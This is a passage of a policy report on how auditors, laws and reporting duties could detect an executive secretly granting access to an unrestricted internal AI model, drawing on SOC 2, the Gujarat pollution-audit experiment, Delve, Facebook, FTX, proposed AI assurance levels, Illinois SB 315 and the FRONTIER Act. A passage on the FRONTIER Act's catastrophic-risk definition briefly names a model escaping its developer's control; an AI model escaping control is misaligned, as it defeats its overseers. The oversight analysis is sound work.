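Judging by public information, the audits probably cover some controls around released models. OpenAI defines its audit scope by listing products. The Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026) describes Claude for Enterprise and Anthropic's developer platform as running in a "production environment" that a SOC 2 Type 2 audit has assessed. A model can't answer customers unless its weights are loaded on the servers that run it. OpenAI's reports also include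 the confidentiality criteria, which can apply to trade secrets as well as customers' data.

An outsider learns nothing from this about master copies of the weights, unreleased models or the helpful-only versions that staff use for testing. OpenAI's list of products does not include a helpful-only model used inside the company. If that model runs on a separate research cluster, both companies could have flawless reports even though no auditor had looked at the system that held the example grant.

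The Cloud Security Alliance recognises the problem in its guidelines for auditing model developers. It advises auditors to confirm that outside assessments cover training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure, and to verify that the company signs its model weights and tracks their versions. A customer could ask an AI company the same questions, and might get answers under a confidentiality agreement.

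Professional standards would allow a much more useful examination. According to the AICPA, accountants can apply its criteria to systems that don't provide a service to customers, so they could examine a research cluster. They can also carry out "agreed-upon procedures", in which the parties specify the tests in advance and the accountant reports the results without giving an overall opinion.

For a permission log, the parties could have the accountant list every change during the year that gave someone access to an unrestricted model, along with who benefited, who approved it and which version of the policy applied. The accountant would report every such change whether or not it broke a rule, so the list would include the careful chief executive's grant as well as the careless one's. Somebody else would have to decide whether the access was justified. The company would also have to agree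 to the examination, and a large customer or a government is probably better placed than the accountant to insist on that.

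## Auditors who are chosen and paid by the company they examine

In nearly every audit market, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor known for leniency may win more work than a strict one. An accountant who reports the example grant gives the chief executive a reason to hire someone else next year. Some of the best evidence on how much this incentive matters comes from factories in western India.

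### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits. Each plant hired an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. Despite these safeguards, many audits cost less than taking the measurements would have, and the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable.

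Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator. They took all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions, most of them textile factories, and randomly chose about half for a reformed scheme in 2009 and 2010. The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. The reform had four parts:

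1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900). Plants outside the scheme reported paying 24,000 on average.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

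The engineers also made surprise visits to some of the plants that still hired their own auditors, to check the old system's accuracy. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 93% of those plants as within the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

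Under the reformed scheme, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to between 5% and 6% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both schemes at once, and these firms reported more violations at the plants that had not hired them, so the drop can't be explained by better auditors moving to the reformed scheme.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the reformed scheme. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% when a plant exceeded it tenfold. The average effect also depends on a few very dirty plants outside the scheme,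 and it fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings.

The regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study.

### What could be copied for AI companies

The central fund looks like the easiest part to copy. AI developers could pay into a fund run by a regulator or an industry body, which would pay the auditors. Random assignment would be harder, because few firms have the skills to examine a frontier AI company, and a new auditor would need months to understand its systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client takes a lot of effort. Drawing one auditor from a list of five every three years would still prevent a company from shopping for a lenient one.

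Re-checking an audit might work better for a permission log than for pollution from a chimney. Pollution varies from day to day, so an engineer who arrives ten days after an honest auditor may get a different reading. With a log, a second examiner could read exactly the same entries as the first and see which problems the first had left out, because a checkpoint held by an outsider would expose any alteration.

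Paying auditors for accuracy requires someone who knows what the auditor should find. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which a monitor's employer sometimes changes something at random and checks whether the monitor reports it. An AI company's board could have an administrator grant someone harmless access without the usual approval, then check whether the auditor reported it. The hardest part might be that the administrator would have to keep the test secret from the chief executive.

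The experiment can't show which of its four changes produced the results, because the treated plants got them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but that comparison was not randomised. The study also lasted only two years, and the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors if it had run longer.

Some differences between factories and AI companies matter more than these limits. An engineer can find a chimney without the plant's help, but an auditor who re-checks a log can't see changes that the company never logged. Instruments can measure pollution against a numerical limit, but they can't show whether two aides need an unrestricted model. Gujarat's regulator was also already willing to cut off a plant's electricity, so an accurate report had consequences. Without a similar threat, better audits of AI companies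 might make reports more honest without changing the companies' behaviour.

### Management override in financial audits

Accountants have long recognised that a company's controls may not bind the people who run it. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of American public companies, has a standard on fraud, AS 2401, in its *Auditing Standards*. Under this standard, auditors must assume that management override could happen at any company, including one whose managers seem honest and whose controls seem to work. They must therefore carry out three procedures in every audit, and each has a plausible equivalent for access rules:

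| Procedure in a financial audit | Possible equivalent for a permission log |
|---|---|
| Test entries in the accounts, especially those made at unusual times, by people who rarely make them, or with little explanation | Test permission changes made late at night, for senior people, or for a reason as vague as "executive review" |
| Compare last year's estimates with what happened, and look for bias | Compare the reasons for last year's exceptions with how people used the access |
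| Ask for the business purpose of significant unusual transactions | Ask why three people need lasting access to an unrestricted model |

The example grant would stand out under the first procedure and be hard to justify under the third. The same might be true of the careful chief executive's version, because the auditor has to ask about its purpose even if the paperwork is in order.

Auditors must vary their tests so that managers can't predict them. If they find fraud by senior managers, they report it directly to the audit committee, a group of board members. At companies listed on American stock exchanges, the committee's members must be independent of management, and the committee hires the auditor. This weakens the auditor's conflict of interest but does not remove it, because the company still pays the auditor.

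These procedures apply to financial statements. An accountant who performs a SOC 2 examination must consider the risk of fraud, but the standards for that work contain no equivalent list of required tests for override. An AI company's customers could ask for such tests in the terms of the engagement.

### Near-identical reports at Delve

Delve sells software that helps companies pass SOC 2 and similar audits. In March 2026, an anonymous critic accused it of fabricating compliance for hundreds of customers. The critic, who claims to work for one of those customers, used a leaked spreadsheet that linked to draft audit reports. Delve had by then raised $32 million at a $300 million valuation, according to Corporate Compliance Insights.

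DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, found the same sentence about security software in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports. The 259 Type 2 reports among them all contained the same test conclusions, with the same word missing from a sentence about security incidents. Some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the customer had described its systems.

Delve denied the allegations. It said that it does not issue audit reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions, and that the evidence it was accused of pre-filling was standard templates (IANS Research, *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance*, 2026). The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reports that in a video on 3 April the founders called the reports about them a "coordinated smear campaign" and accused the critic of fabricating claims and taking data out of context. By then the startup accelerator Y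 Combinator had removed Delve from its programme. Delve dropped some audit firms and offered customers free new audits, and its chief executive admitted that it "grew too fast and fell short", according to a summary of TechCrunch's reporting by UDLAP, a Mexican university.

Templates could explain why hundreds of companies described their security in the same words, but they explain the test results much less well. According to all 259 Type 2 reports, the company had made no significant change to its key staff or their responsibilities during the period, so the auditor couldn't test the relevant control. If each company had a 2% chance of making such a change, the chance that none did would be about 0.5%. The leaked documents were drafts that auditors could have corrected before signing, but DeepDelver compared some with the final versions and found no difference except the signature.

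The prices resemble those in Gujarat. Delve first quoted DeepDelver's employer $15,000 for SOC 2, then agreed to $6,000 for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a security test. A director of one of the certification firms that Delve used later offered DeepDelver the SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits for less than $2,000, which seems too little to pay for proper testing of a company's controls.

In May 2026 the AICPA responded to the wider problem, without naming Delve, by warning its peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work, that reading a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), reviewers who see signs of trouble, such as implausibly short timelines, may pick several engagements, often about five, and compare the reports. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the work does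 not meet professional standards, and the firm may have to revise its procedures or have an outsider review its completed audits. From June, AICPA staff planned to contact the leaders of reviews that involve SOC 2 work.

Comparing an auditor's reports for different clients is easy and would expose the kind of copying DeepDelver describes. It would be less likely to expose an auditor who wrote an original report for each client but overlooked the chief executive's access in every one.

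### PwC's assessments of Facebook

In 2012 Facebook settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, that it had misled users about privacy. The settlement required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an outside assessor review it every two years for 20 years. Facebook paid the assessor, PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), and chose it subject to the FTC's approval.

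In its assessment for February 2015 to February 2017, PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information. Facebook had learned from a newspaper in December 2015 that the developer of a personality quiz had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The quiz had also collected information about its users' friends, and Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people might have been affected. PwC's previous assessment, which covered the period when the quiz collected most of the data, was also favourable.

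The FTC's 2019 complaint describes exceptions to an announced access rule that resemble the example grant even more closely. Facebook had announced that outside apps would lose access to data about users' friends, and most did by the spring of 2015. But according to the FTC, Facebook privately let dozens of developers keep that access, in some cases until June 2018. Several of these exceptions lasted through the entire period that PwC assessed.

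Nobody has shown that PwC softened its findings to keep Facebook as a client. It may just have tested the controls that Facebook described, as SOC 2 auditors do, and found that most of them worked. If so, choosing an honest auditor would not solve the problem.

Under the old order, the FTC had the power to approve Facebook's assessor, but this was evidently not enough. When Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty in 2019, the FTC also changed the terms of the assessments. Assessors now have to gather and test evidence themselves and may not rely primarily on what management tells them, and Facebook may not mislead them. The FTC can remove assessors, who report to a committee of independent directors.

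### FTX's exemption for Alameda

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned most of the trading firm Alameda Research. The exchange's software automatically closed customers' positions when their losses outgrew their collateral. In 2019 FTX's programmers added a setting, "allow negative", that let Alameda's account fall below zero. Alameda eventually had a $65 billion credit line, which it used to spend customers' deposits. When customers tried to withdraw their money in November 2022, FTX was about $8 billion short.

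Prager Metis audited FTX's international exchange and Armanino audited its American one, and both firms gave clean opinions on the accounts for 2020 and 2021. John Ray, who took over FTX in bankruptcy, told the court that he did not think anyone should rely on those audited accounts.

This case is the most like the example grant of the three. An executive had staff change a setting to benefit people close to him, the change had no expiry date, and customers knew nothing about it. The compulsory tests for management override might have missed the setting, because it was a line of software, not an entry in the accounts. A financial auditor would be more likely to notice its effect, a huge debt owed by a firm with the same owner. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, alleged that Prager Metis had failed to understand the risk this relationship created.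 The firm paid $745,000 to settle those charges in 2024 without admitting or denying them.

American law requires an auditor's opinion on internal controls only from larger public companies, so FTX, as a private company, did not need one. A SOC 2 examination might have covered changes to the software, but the exemption could have passed if FTX had described it as an authorised feature.

### Reputation, liability and peer review

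Defenders of the present system can reply that such failures are unusual among reputable firms. A large accounting firm has a valuable reputation to protect, clients and investors can sue it, and other accountants review its work. Delve's case fits this reply fairly well, since DeepDelver accuses obscure firms of signing hundreds of prepared reports, and a large firm would risk far more by doing the same. Duflo and colleagues found signs in Gujarat that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, which gives the reply some support. The three cases also attracted attention because the audits failed, so they can't show how often audits fail.

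Reputation didn't prevent false reports from being common in Gujarat, though, and it hasn't kept the largest firms out of trouble. *2025 Developments for Auditor Regulations Under the US Securities Laws* recounts that KPMG, one of the four biggest accounting firms in the world, has admitted to cheating on its regulator's inspections. A 2025 report by members of the US Senate also harshly criticised KPMG's role in the bank failures of 2023. Duflo and colleagues expect reputation to work better in markets with few auditors, but they doubt that it is enough without a regulator.

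Liability works best when an identifiable client or investor loses money by relying on an audit. If an AI company's chief executive used an unrestricted model to break into a competitor's email, the competitor would probably never have seen the AI company's SOC 2 report, so a court might find that the auditor owed the competitor nothing.

An audit firm needs a peer review only every three years, according to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). The firm normally chooses and pays its reviewer, so the reviewer has the same kind of conflict of interest as the auditor. Reviewers also read the auditor's files rather than inspect the client's systems, so they would be unlikely to learn of the example grant if the company kept it out of the audit.

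The reply therefore answers the worry about invented tests much better than the worry about a narrow scope. A reputable firm probably wouldn't copy its conclusions from a template, but it could examine everything the company asked it to and still miss that three people had access to an unrestricted model. To reduce that risk, an AI company could have independent directors set the scope of the audit and hire the auditor for a fixed fee and a term of several years. This would keep the chief executive from dismissing the auditor over an unwelcome finding, but it would help only if the chief executive couldn't dismiss the directors either.

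## Audits designed for frontier AI developers

Since 2025, researchers and legislators have proposed audits that would cover AI companies' products as well as their research clusters, unreleased models and executives' decisions about them. Illinois has passed a law that requires one kind of these audits from 2028.

### Checking a company against its own safety framework

In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Homewood and colleagues (2025) proposed that an independent outsider assess whether a developer follows its published safety framework. They described options, from minimal to comprehensive, for who conducts the review, what information the reviewer considers, how much the company discloses and when reviews take place. They expected reviews to improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company, but also to cost money, create security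 risks and sometimes damage the company's reputation.

For the example grant, a safety framework is a more useful audit standard than a company's promises to its customers. A reviewer who audited OpenAI against its Governance Framework would have to examine how it protects unreleased weights, which a SOC 2 auditor might never do. But the company also writes the framework, and a limit as loose as "authorized personnel" would not exclude the chief executive. A framework that named the roles allowed to use unrestricted models, and barred people from approving their own access, would give the reviewer specific rules to test.

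The reviewer's sources also matter. A reviewer who has the permission log can look for the grant, but one who relies on reading policies and interviewing managers will learn of it only if a manager mentions it. If the finished report goes only to the chief executive, the board may never hear about the grant.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, which makes it harder for executives to pick a lenient one. The Trust's members have no financial stake in the company and appoint some of its directors. They still have to know what to ask about, which is difficult if the problem is a secret. Even without suspecting anyone, they could make a standing request, perhaps every quarter, for a list of everyone who has had access to a helpful-only model and when they had it.

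### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should examine the whole company, because an accurate audit of one system can still mislead people about the developer. They describe several ways this can happen, two of which could hide the example grant. A company may have internal tools with broader permissions than its public product, so an auditor who looks only at the product misses the riskier system. A company may also protect its public interface well but its weights and research systems badly.

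They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit:

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can examine | Deception they could detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system through its interface, some internal documents, the company's written statements | No deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Several systems, samples of logs, records of decisions, staff from several departments | Cherry-picked test results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined |
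| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any model, system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment, unless someone has compromised the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware attestation and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including hidden systems without safeguards |

**At AAL-1**, an auditor would almost certainly miss the example grant. The audit covers a single system, and the auditor accepts most of the company's statements at face value. For instance, nobody checks a chief executive's signed statement that only authorised staff can use unrestricted models.

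**At AAL-2**, the auditors have a reasonable chance of finding the grant. They need versions of a model without safeguards to find out the worst it could do, so they would know the unrestricted model exists and could ask who else uses it. They also compare written policies with what staff do, which might expose the missing approval. But they examine samples and assume the company is not actively deceiving them. If the company commissioned an audit once a year, the grant could be a year old before the auditors arrived, and the audit would then take months.

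**At AAL-3**, auditors could learn of the grant within days, or the same night. Brundage and colleagues want them to review major decisions as they happen, including exceptions to safety rules, but this review would cover the grant only if somebody treated it as an exception. The automated monitoring they describe covers models' behaviour, deployments and computing use, and three people using an existing model would barely affect any of these. But the auditors may examine any system, so they could ask for a live copy of the permission log.

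**At AAL-4**, an administrator who opened the access without logging it would face several independent checks. Hardware attestation could reveal that a server was running unapproved software, and separate audit teams could make surprise visits. Staff could claim a reward for reporting certain kinds of concealment. If the company had a hardware gate that blocked access until it was logged, the auditors could see the grant before the chief executive used it.

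In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Companies are therefore likely to start with audits that assume honest management, which would catch plenty of carelessness but are poorly suited to catching a chief executive who is hiding something.

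Money is probably not the main obstacle to the higher audit levels. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. For a company with yearly revenue of $2 billion, a $5 million audit would cost 0.25% of revenue. At AAL-3, somebody other than the audited company would have to pay, as in the Gujarat experiment.

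### Protecting secrets from the auditors

Each auditor with deep access to a company's secrets adds to the risk that those secrets will be leaked or stolen. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from corporate mergers, where small teams read confidential files in a closed environment. Auditors could work on the company's premises, use devices the company monitors, or divide the audit so that nobody sees everything.

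Software can also let auditors run tests without taking the underlying data away. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on specially protected chips, but only with small systems not in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues add that the audited company should not be able to watch the tests, since it might prepare its models for them.

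An audit of permission changes carries less risk than most, because the auditor needs log entries and policies but not model weights. If the company forbade the auditor to copy the entries, the auditor could keep a log checkpoint and ask for a consistency proof on the next visit.

A company could also cite security to keep auditors from seeing embarrassing records. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial audit standards already provide. If the chief executive withheld entry six of the log, the auditor could report the refusal.

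### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) became law in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe Illinois as the first state to make AI developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Laws in California and New York, and parts of the EU's AI Act, rely more on companies' own disclosures, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

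The act applies to frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains. Each must publish a safety framework and update it yearly. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarises what the framework must address, including cybersecurity, internal governance and risks from the company's own use of its models. The inclusion of internal use could allow an auditor to examine a helpful-only model even if no customer ever uses it.

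The act also regulates auditors' access to information, the contents of their reports, how long companies keep the results and what they publish. The rules on access matter most for the example grant, because an auditor has a chance of finding the three names only if they can demand records of who used internal models. The framework and a description of the controls would not reveal those names.

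Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A chief executive who made the example grant in January 2027 would have at least a year before compulsory audits began.

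### The FRONTIER Act's auditors and verifiers

A bill in Congress would give the largest developers two outside examiners. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a compliance auditor would check whether the company follows its framework, and a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department would judge whether the framework and the company's governance are good enough.

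| | Compliance auditor | Licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered, by their figures for the past three years | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| How often they report | Every year | At least every six months |
| Who receives the report | The company, which publishes a redacted copy within 30 days | The government and the company at the same time |

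The compliance auditor would have a right to timely access to all the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit. The company could require the auditor to read documents on its premises and could restrict note-taking and copying. In the report, the auditor would have to describe important departures from the framework and the company's reasons for them. The auditor would also assess internal controls in detail, including whether the company has given the senior staff responsible for the framework enough power. For example, the auditor could report that the head of security has no real ability to refuse the chief executive.

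The bill's independence rules are weaker. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the findings. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor.

The company could remove information from the published report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, among other reasons. It would have to describe and justify what it removed, and keep the removed text for at least five years. The public would probably not learn the three names in the example grant, but officials might see more. One clause requires the company to send the Commerce Department a redacted copy, but the general rule on redactions requires an unredacted copy as well.

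Officials would receive the verifier's report at the same time as the chief executive, so he would have no opportunity to delay it or argue for a milder version first. A company might object that it should be able to correct mistakes before the report goes out, and Brundage and colleagues also want audited companies to have that opportunity. The verifier could address this by checking individual facts with staff during its work, and still send its conclusions to officials and the chief executive together.

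A verifier could also catch a chief executive who amends the policy before acting. A compliance auditor would find that everyone had followed the framework, but a verifier could judge the framework inadequate because it lets a chief executive authorise himself. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises this system for using specialists' expertise without writing technical standards into law.

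The bill's definition of catastrophic risk limits the verifier's remit, however. It covers a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping someone develop a biological or cyber weapon or escaping its developer's control. An executive's access to a model that could help build such weapons would plausibly count, but his use of it to read a competitor's email would not. The definition also does not mention a gradual accumulation of power.

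The bill also gives verifiers a reason to report problems. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it had checked turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. Some verifiers might respond by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make the important ones harder to find.

In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026), Jim Germer called the bill a meaningful step forward but warned that oversight would begin too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen. The audit clause supports his concern about records because it requires the company to keep the audit report for as long as one of its frontier models is deployed, plus five years, but not to log permission changes.

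Lori Trahan, one of the original sponsors, has since revised the bill. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the new version still relies on independent verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards. It would leave stronger state laws in force, so the Illinois audits could continue. Obernolte had not formally joined the revised bill by early December, and Congress had passed neither version.

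### Government evaluators inside the company

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House, would station government evaluators inside AI companies. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of three current proposals on frontier AI. The other two, the FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would rely on independent verifiers. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a model's release.

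The evaluators would test models before a company deployed them to customers or to its own staff. Including internal deployment is valuable, but the example grant gives three more people access to a model that some staff already use. If the evaluators had approved that earlier deployment, the grant might not count as a new deployment.

Evaluators who work on site could still notice things that a visitor would miss. They would know the staff who run the unrestricted model, and an uneasy administrator might find it easier to talk to them than to call a regulator. But they could also grow friendly with the people they are supposed to watch. To see the grant reliably, they would need access to the permission log as well as the models.

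Unlike a private auditor, their employer would not depend on the company's fees, but a government that relied on the company's models might put political pressure on them.

Most of the draft's provisions would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the draft's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing.

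### Voluntary audits and the shortage of auditors

Some companies have promised to hire auditors without a law requiring it. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company agreed to have an independent external auditor assess its internal controls. A board committee would evaluate the reports of both internal and external auditors.

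The accord's controls deal mainly with what models do. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, they are supposed to monitor a model's capabilities and whether it behaves as intended, and to prevent it from hacking other systems. An auditor could assess all of that without asking which executives use an unrestricted model. Duball also notes that the White House announced no way to enforce the commitments.

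In December the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. They may also start work before the standards exist. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in an article whose title means *White House super intelligence task force meets six companies*, adds that the parties had not fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor.

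While the terms are still open, a board committee could, without needing Congress's permission, define access to unrestricted models as a critical area and have the auditor report directly to the committee each time a senior executive is given that access.

Finding enough competent auditors may be harder. Six large companies are looking for auditors at the same time, and few organisations understand both frontier models and the security of the systems that hold them. A rush could also attract firms that sell cheap signatures, as Delve's critic accused its auditors of doing. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation scheme, a body that audits the auditors, and teams in which a lead auditor hires specialists for particular tasks.

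Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the government had licensed one with room for another client. Companies would therefore not be forced to hire whoever was available, but a shortage of verifiers could postpone the assessments indefinitely.

An audit of permission changes can make better use of scarce experts than a full safety audit can. An ordinary security auditor can check whether someone independent approved each grant and whether the policy at the time allowed it. An AI specialist would need to review only the few entries that require judging whether an executive has a good reason to use an unrestricted model.

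### Continuous access and audits triggered by a change

Yearly audits suit things that change slowly, but at a company that changes permissions every day, a favourable report can be out of date within a day. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that auditors examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review major releases and serious incidents when they occur, and use software to monitor anything that changes from day to day.

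The choice of schedule makes a large difference to how soon an auditor sees the example grant:

| Schedule | When the auditor could see the grant | How the chief executive might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit | After six months on average and a year at most, plus the time the audit takes | Hope that the auditor's sample leaves it out |
| Audit triggered by a change | Within days or weeks | Have the company decide that the change is too minor to count |
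| Continuous copy of the log | Within minutes, or on Monday if a person has to read it | Keep the change out of the log |

Auditing only after important changes is cheaper than giving auditors continuous access, but its value depends on who decides which changes are important. The usual triggers are events such as a new model or a serious incident, so giving three people access to an existing model would not usually trigger an audit. If managers decide, the chief executive can influence them. It would be safer to have software apply a fixed rule to every log entry.

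The auditor would have to run that software, because the company could quietly switch off its own copy. Each new entry would go to the auditor automatically. This continuous access doesn't require a permanent connection into the company's systems, because the entries can travel only from the company to the auditor. Someone who hacked the auditor would get a list of names and permissions, which is harmful in itself, but no route to the model weights.

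Long engagements also carry a risk. An auditor who watches one company for years will learn its systems well, but will probably also get to know and like its staff. Gujarat barred auditors from staying with a plant for more than three years in a row, whereas AAL-3 depends on an engagement of several years. Brundage and colleagues would counter this risk by using more than one auditor and having a separate body inspect the audit.

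They also propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that a finding expire automatically when one of its assumptions stops being true. A permission log would make this fairly easy. Suppose an auditor certifies that only the safety-testing team can use the unrestricted model, and ties the certificate to version 11 of the policy and the latest checkpoint. The example grant on Friday night would contradict this, so the auditor's software would mark the certificate as expired. Customers who looked it up on Saturday would learn that the auditor no longer vouched for the company's claim, but not who had gained access.

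## Duties to report changes, and what they leave out

A reporting duty obliges a company to announce changes to its access rules instead of leaving an auditor to find them. Three American states have passed laws requiring large AI developers to announce important changes to their safety frameworks. None of these laws clearly requires a company to announce that its chief executive has gained access to an unrestricted model.

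### Notices of an amended safety framework

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework. Within 30 days of making a "material modification", the developer must publish the new version with a justification. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sets the same rule. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the rule almost word for word.

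Only California's rule was in force in December 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois act doesn't require a framework until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so its rule on amendments will have little effect before then.

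The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets a much shorter deadline. Companies sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, signatories commit to creating, implementing and updating a framework. They send each update to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, within five business days of confirming it. A changelog must explain how and why the framework changed. METR's outline (2025), which links the parts of a framework to the code, has a section for this changelog and another for events that should prompt a reassessment.

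The FRONTIER Act would create a federal version. The July text went to House committees as H.R. 9925, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Targeted News Service reported that Lori Trahan published a summary of the revised bill on 19 November, with the full text to follow, so the details below may change.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the company may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
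| California, New York and Illinois | Material modification of the framework | 30 days | The public, through the company's website | Text whose removal is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws |
| EU Code of Practice | Any update of the framework | Five business days | The AI Office | Nothing from the AI Office, but sensitive details from any public summary |
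| FRONTIER Act, July text | Material modification of the framework | 30 days for the justification | The public, through the company's website | Similar grounds to the states', plus the company's "risk-prevention mechanisms", but the Commerce Department gets an unredacted copy |

Like the July text, the three states' laws require a company to justify and keep what it redacts, but they don't require it to send anyone an unredacted copy of an amended framework. The FRONTIER Act's extra ground for redaction is very broad. A rule on who may use an unrestricted model is a risk-prevention mechanism, so a company could probably redact most of its reasons for loosening such a rule, though officials could still read them.

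The state laws don't define "material", so the company is the first to judge whether a change qualifies. The July text of the FRONTIER Act defines a material modification as a significant change to the framework, including a significant change in how the company manages catastrophic risk under it. On a generous reading, that covers a change in practice even if the framework's wording stays the same. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to write more exact criteria.

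The more detailed a company's framework is, the less the company can loosen its rules without amending the framework. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" security and governance, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them.

### What the example grant would trigger

The administrator changed a setting on Friday night but didn't change any documents, so neither the state laws nor the EU code's rule on updates requires notice. Someone could argue that the new setting changed how the company manages risk, which might require notice under the FRONTIER Act, but only if giving three more users access to an existing model counts as a significant change.

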